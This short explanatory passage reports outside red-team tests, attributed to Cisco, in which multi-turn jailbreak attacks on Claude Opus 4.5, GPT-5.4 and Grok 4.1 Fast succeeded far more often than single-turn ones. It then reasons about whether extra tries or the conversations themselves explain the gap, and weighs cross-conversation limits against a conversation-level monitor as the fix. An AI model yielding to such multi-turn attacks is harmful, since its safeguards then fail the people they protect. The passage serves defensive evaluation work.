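Outside tests still find that multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single-turn ones. Cisco, which sells AI security products, found that single-turn attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time and multi-turn attacks 11.16%. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was 44.83 percentage points lower with reasoning turned on.

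A developer can't tell from these gaps alone which defence to strengthen. If all requests were equally difficult, five independent tries at 2.19% would succeed 10.5% of the time, and ten at 2.74% would succeed 24.3% of the time. Both figures are close to Cisco's multi-turn results. Extra tries could therefore explain the gaps, in which case limits across conversations would help most. But the conversations themselves could also be the cause, and then the developer would need a better conversation-level monitor.
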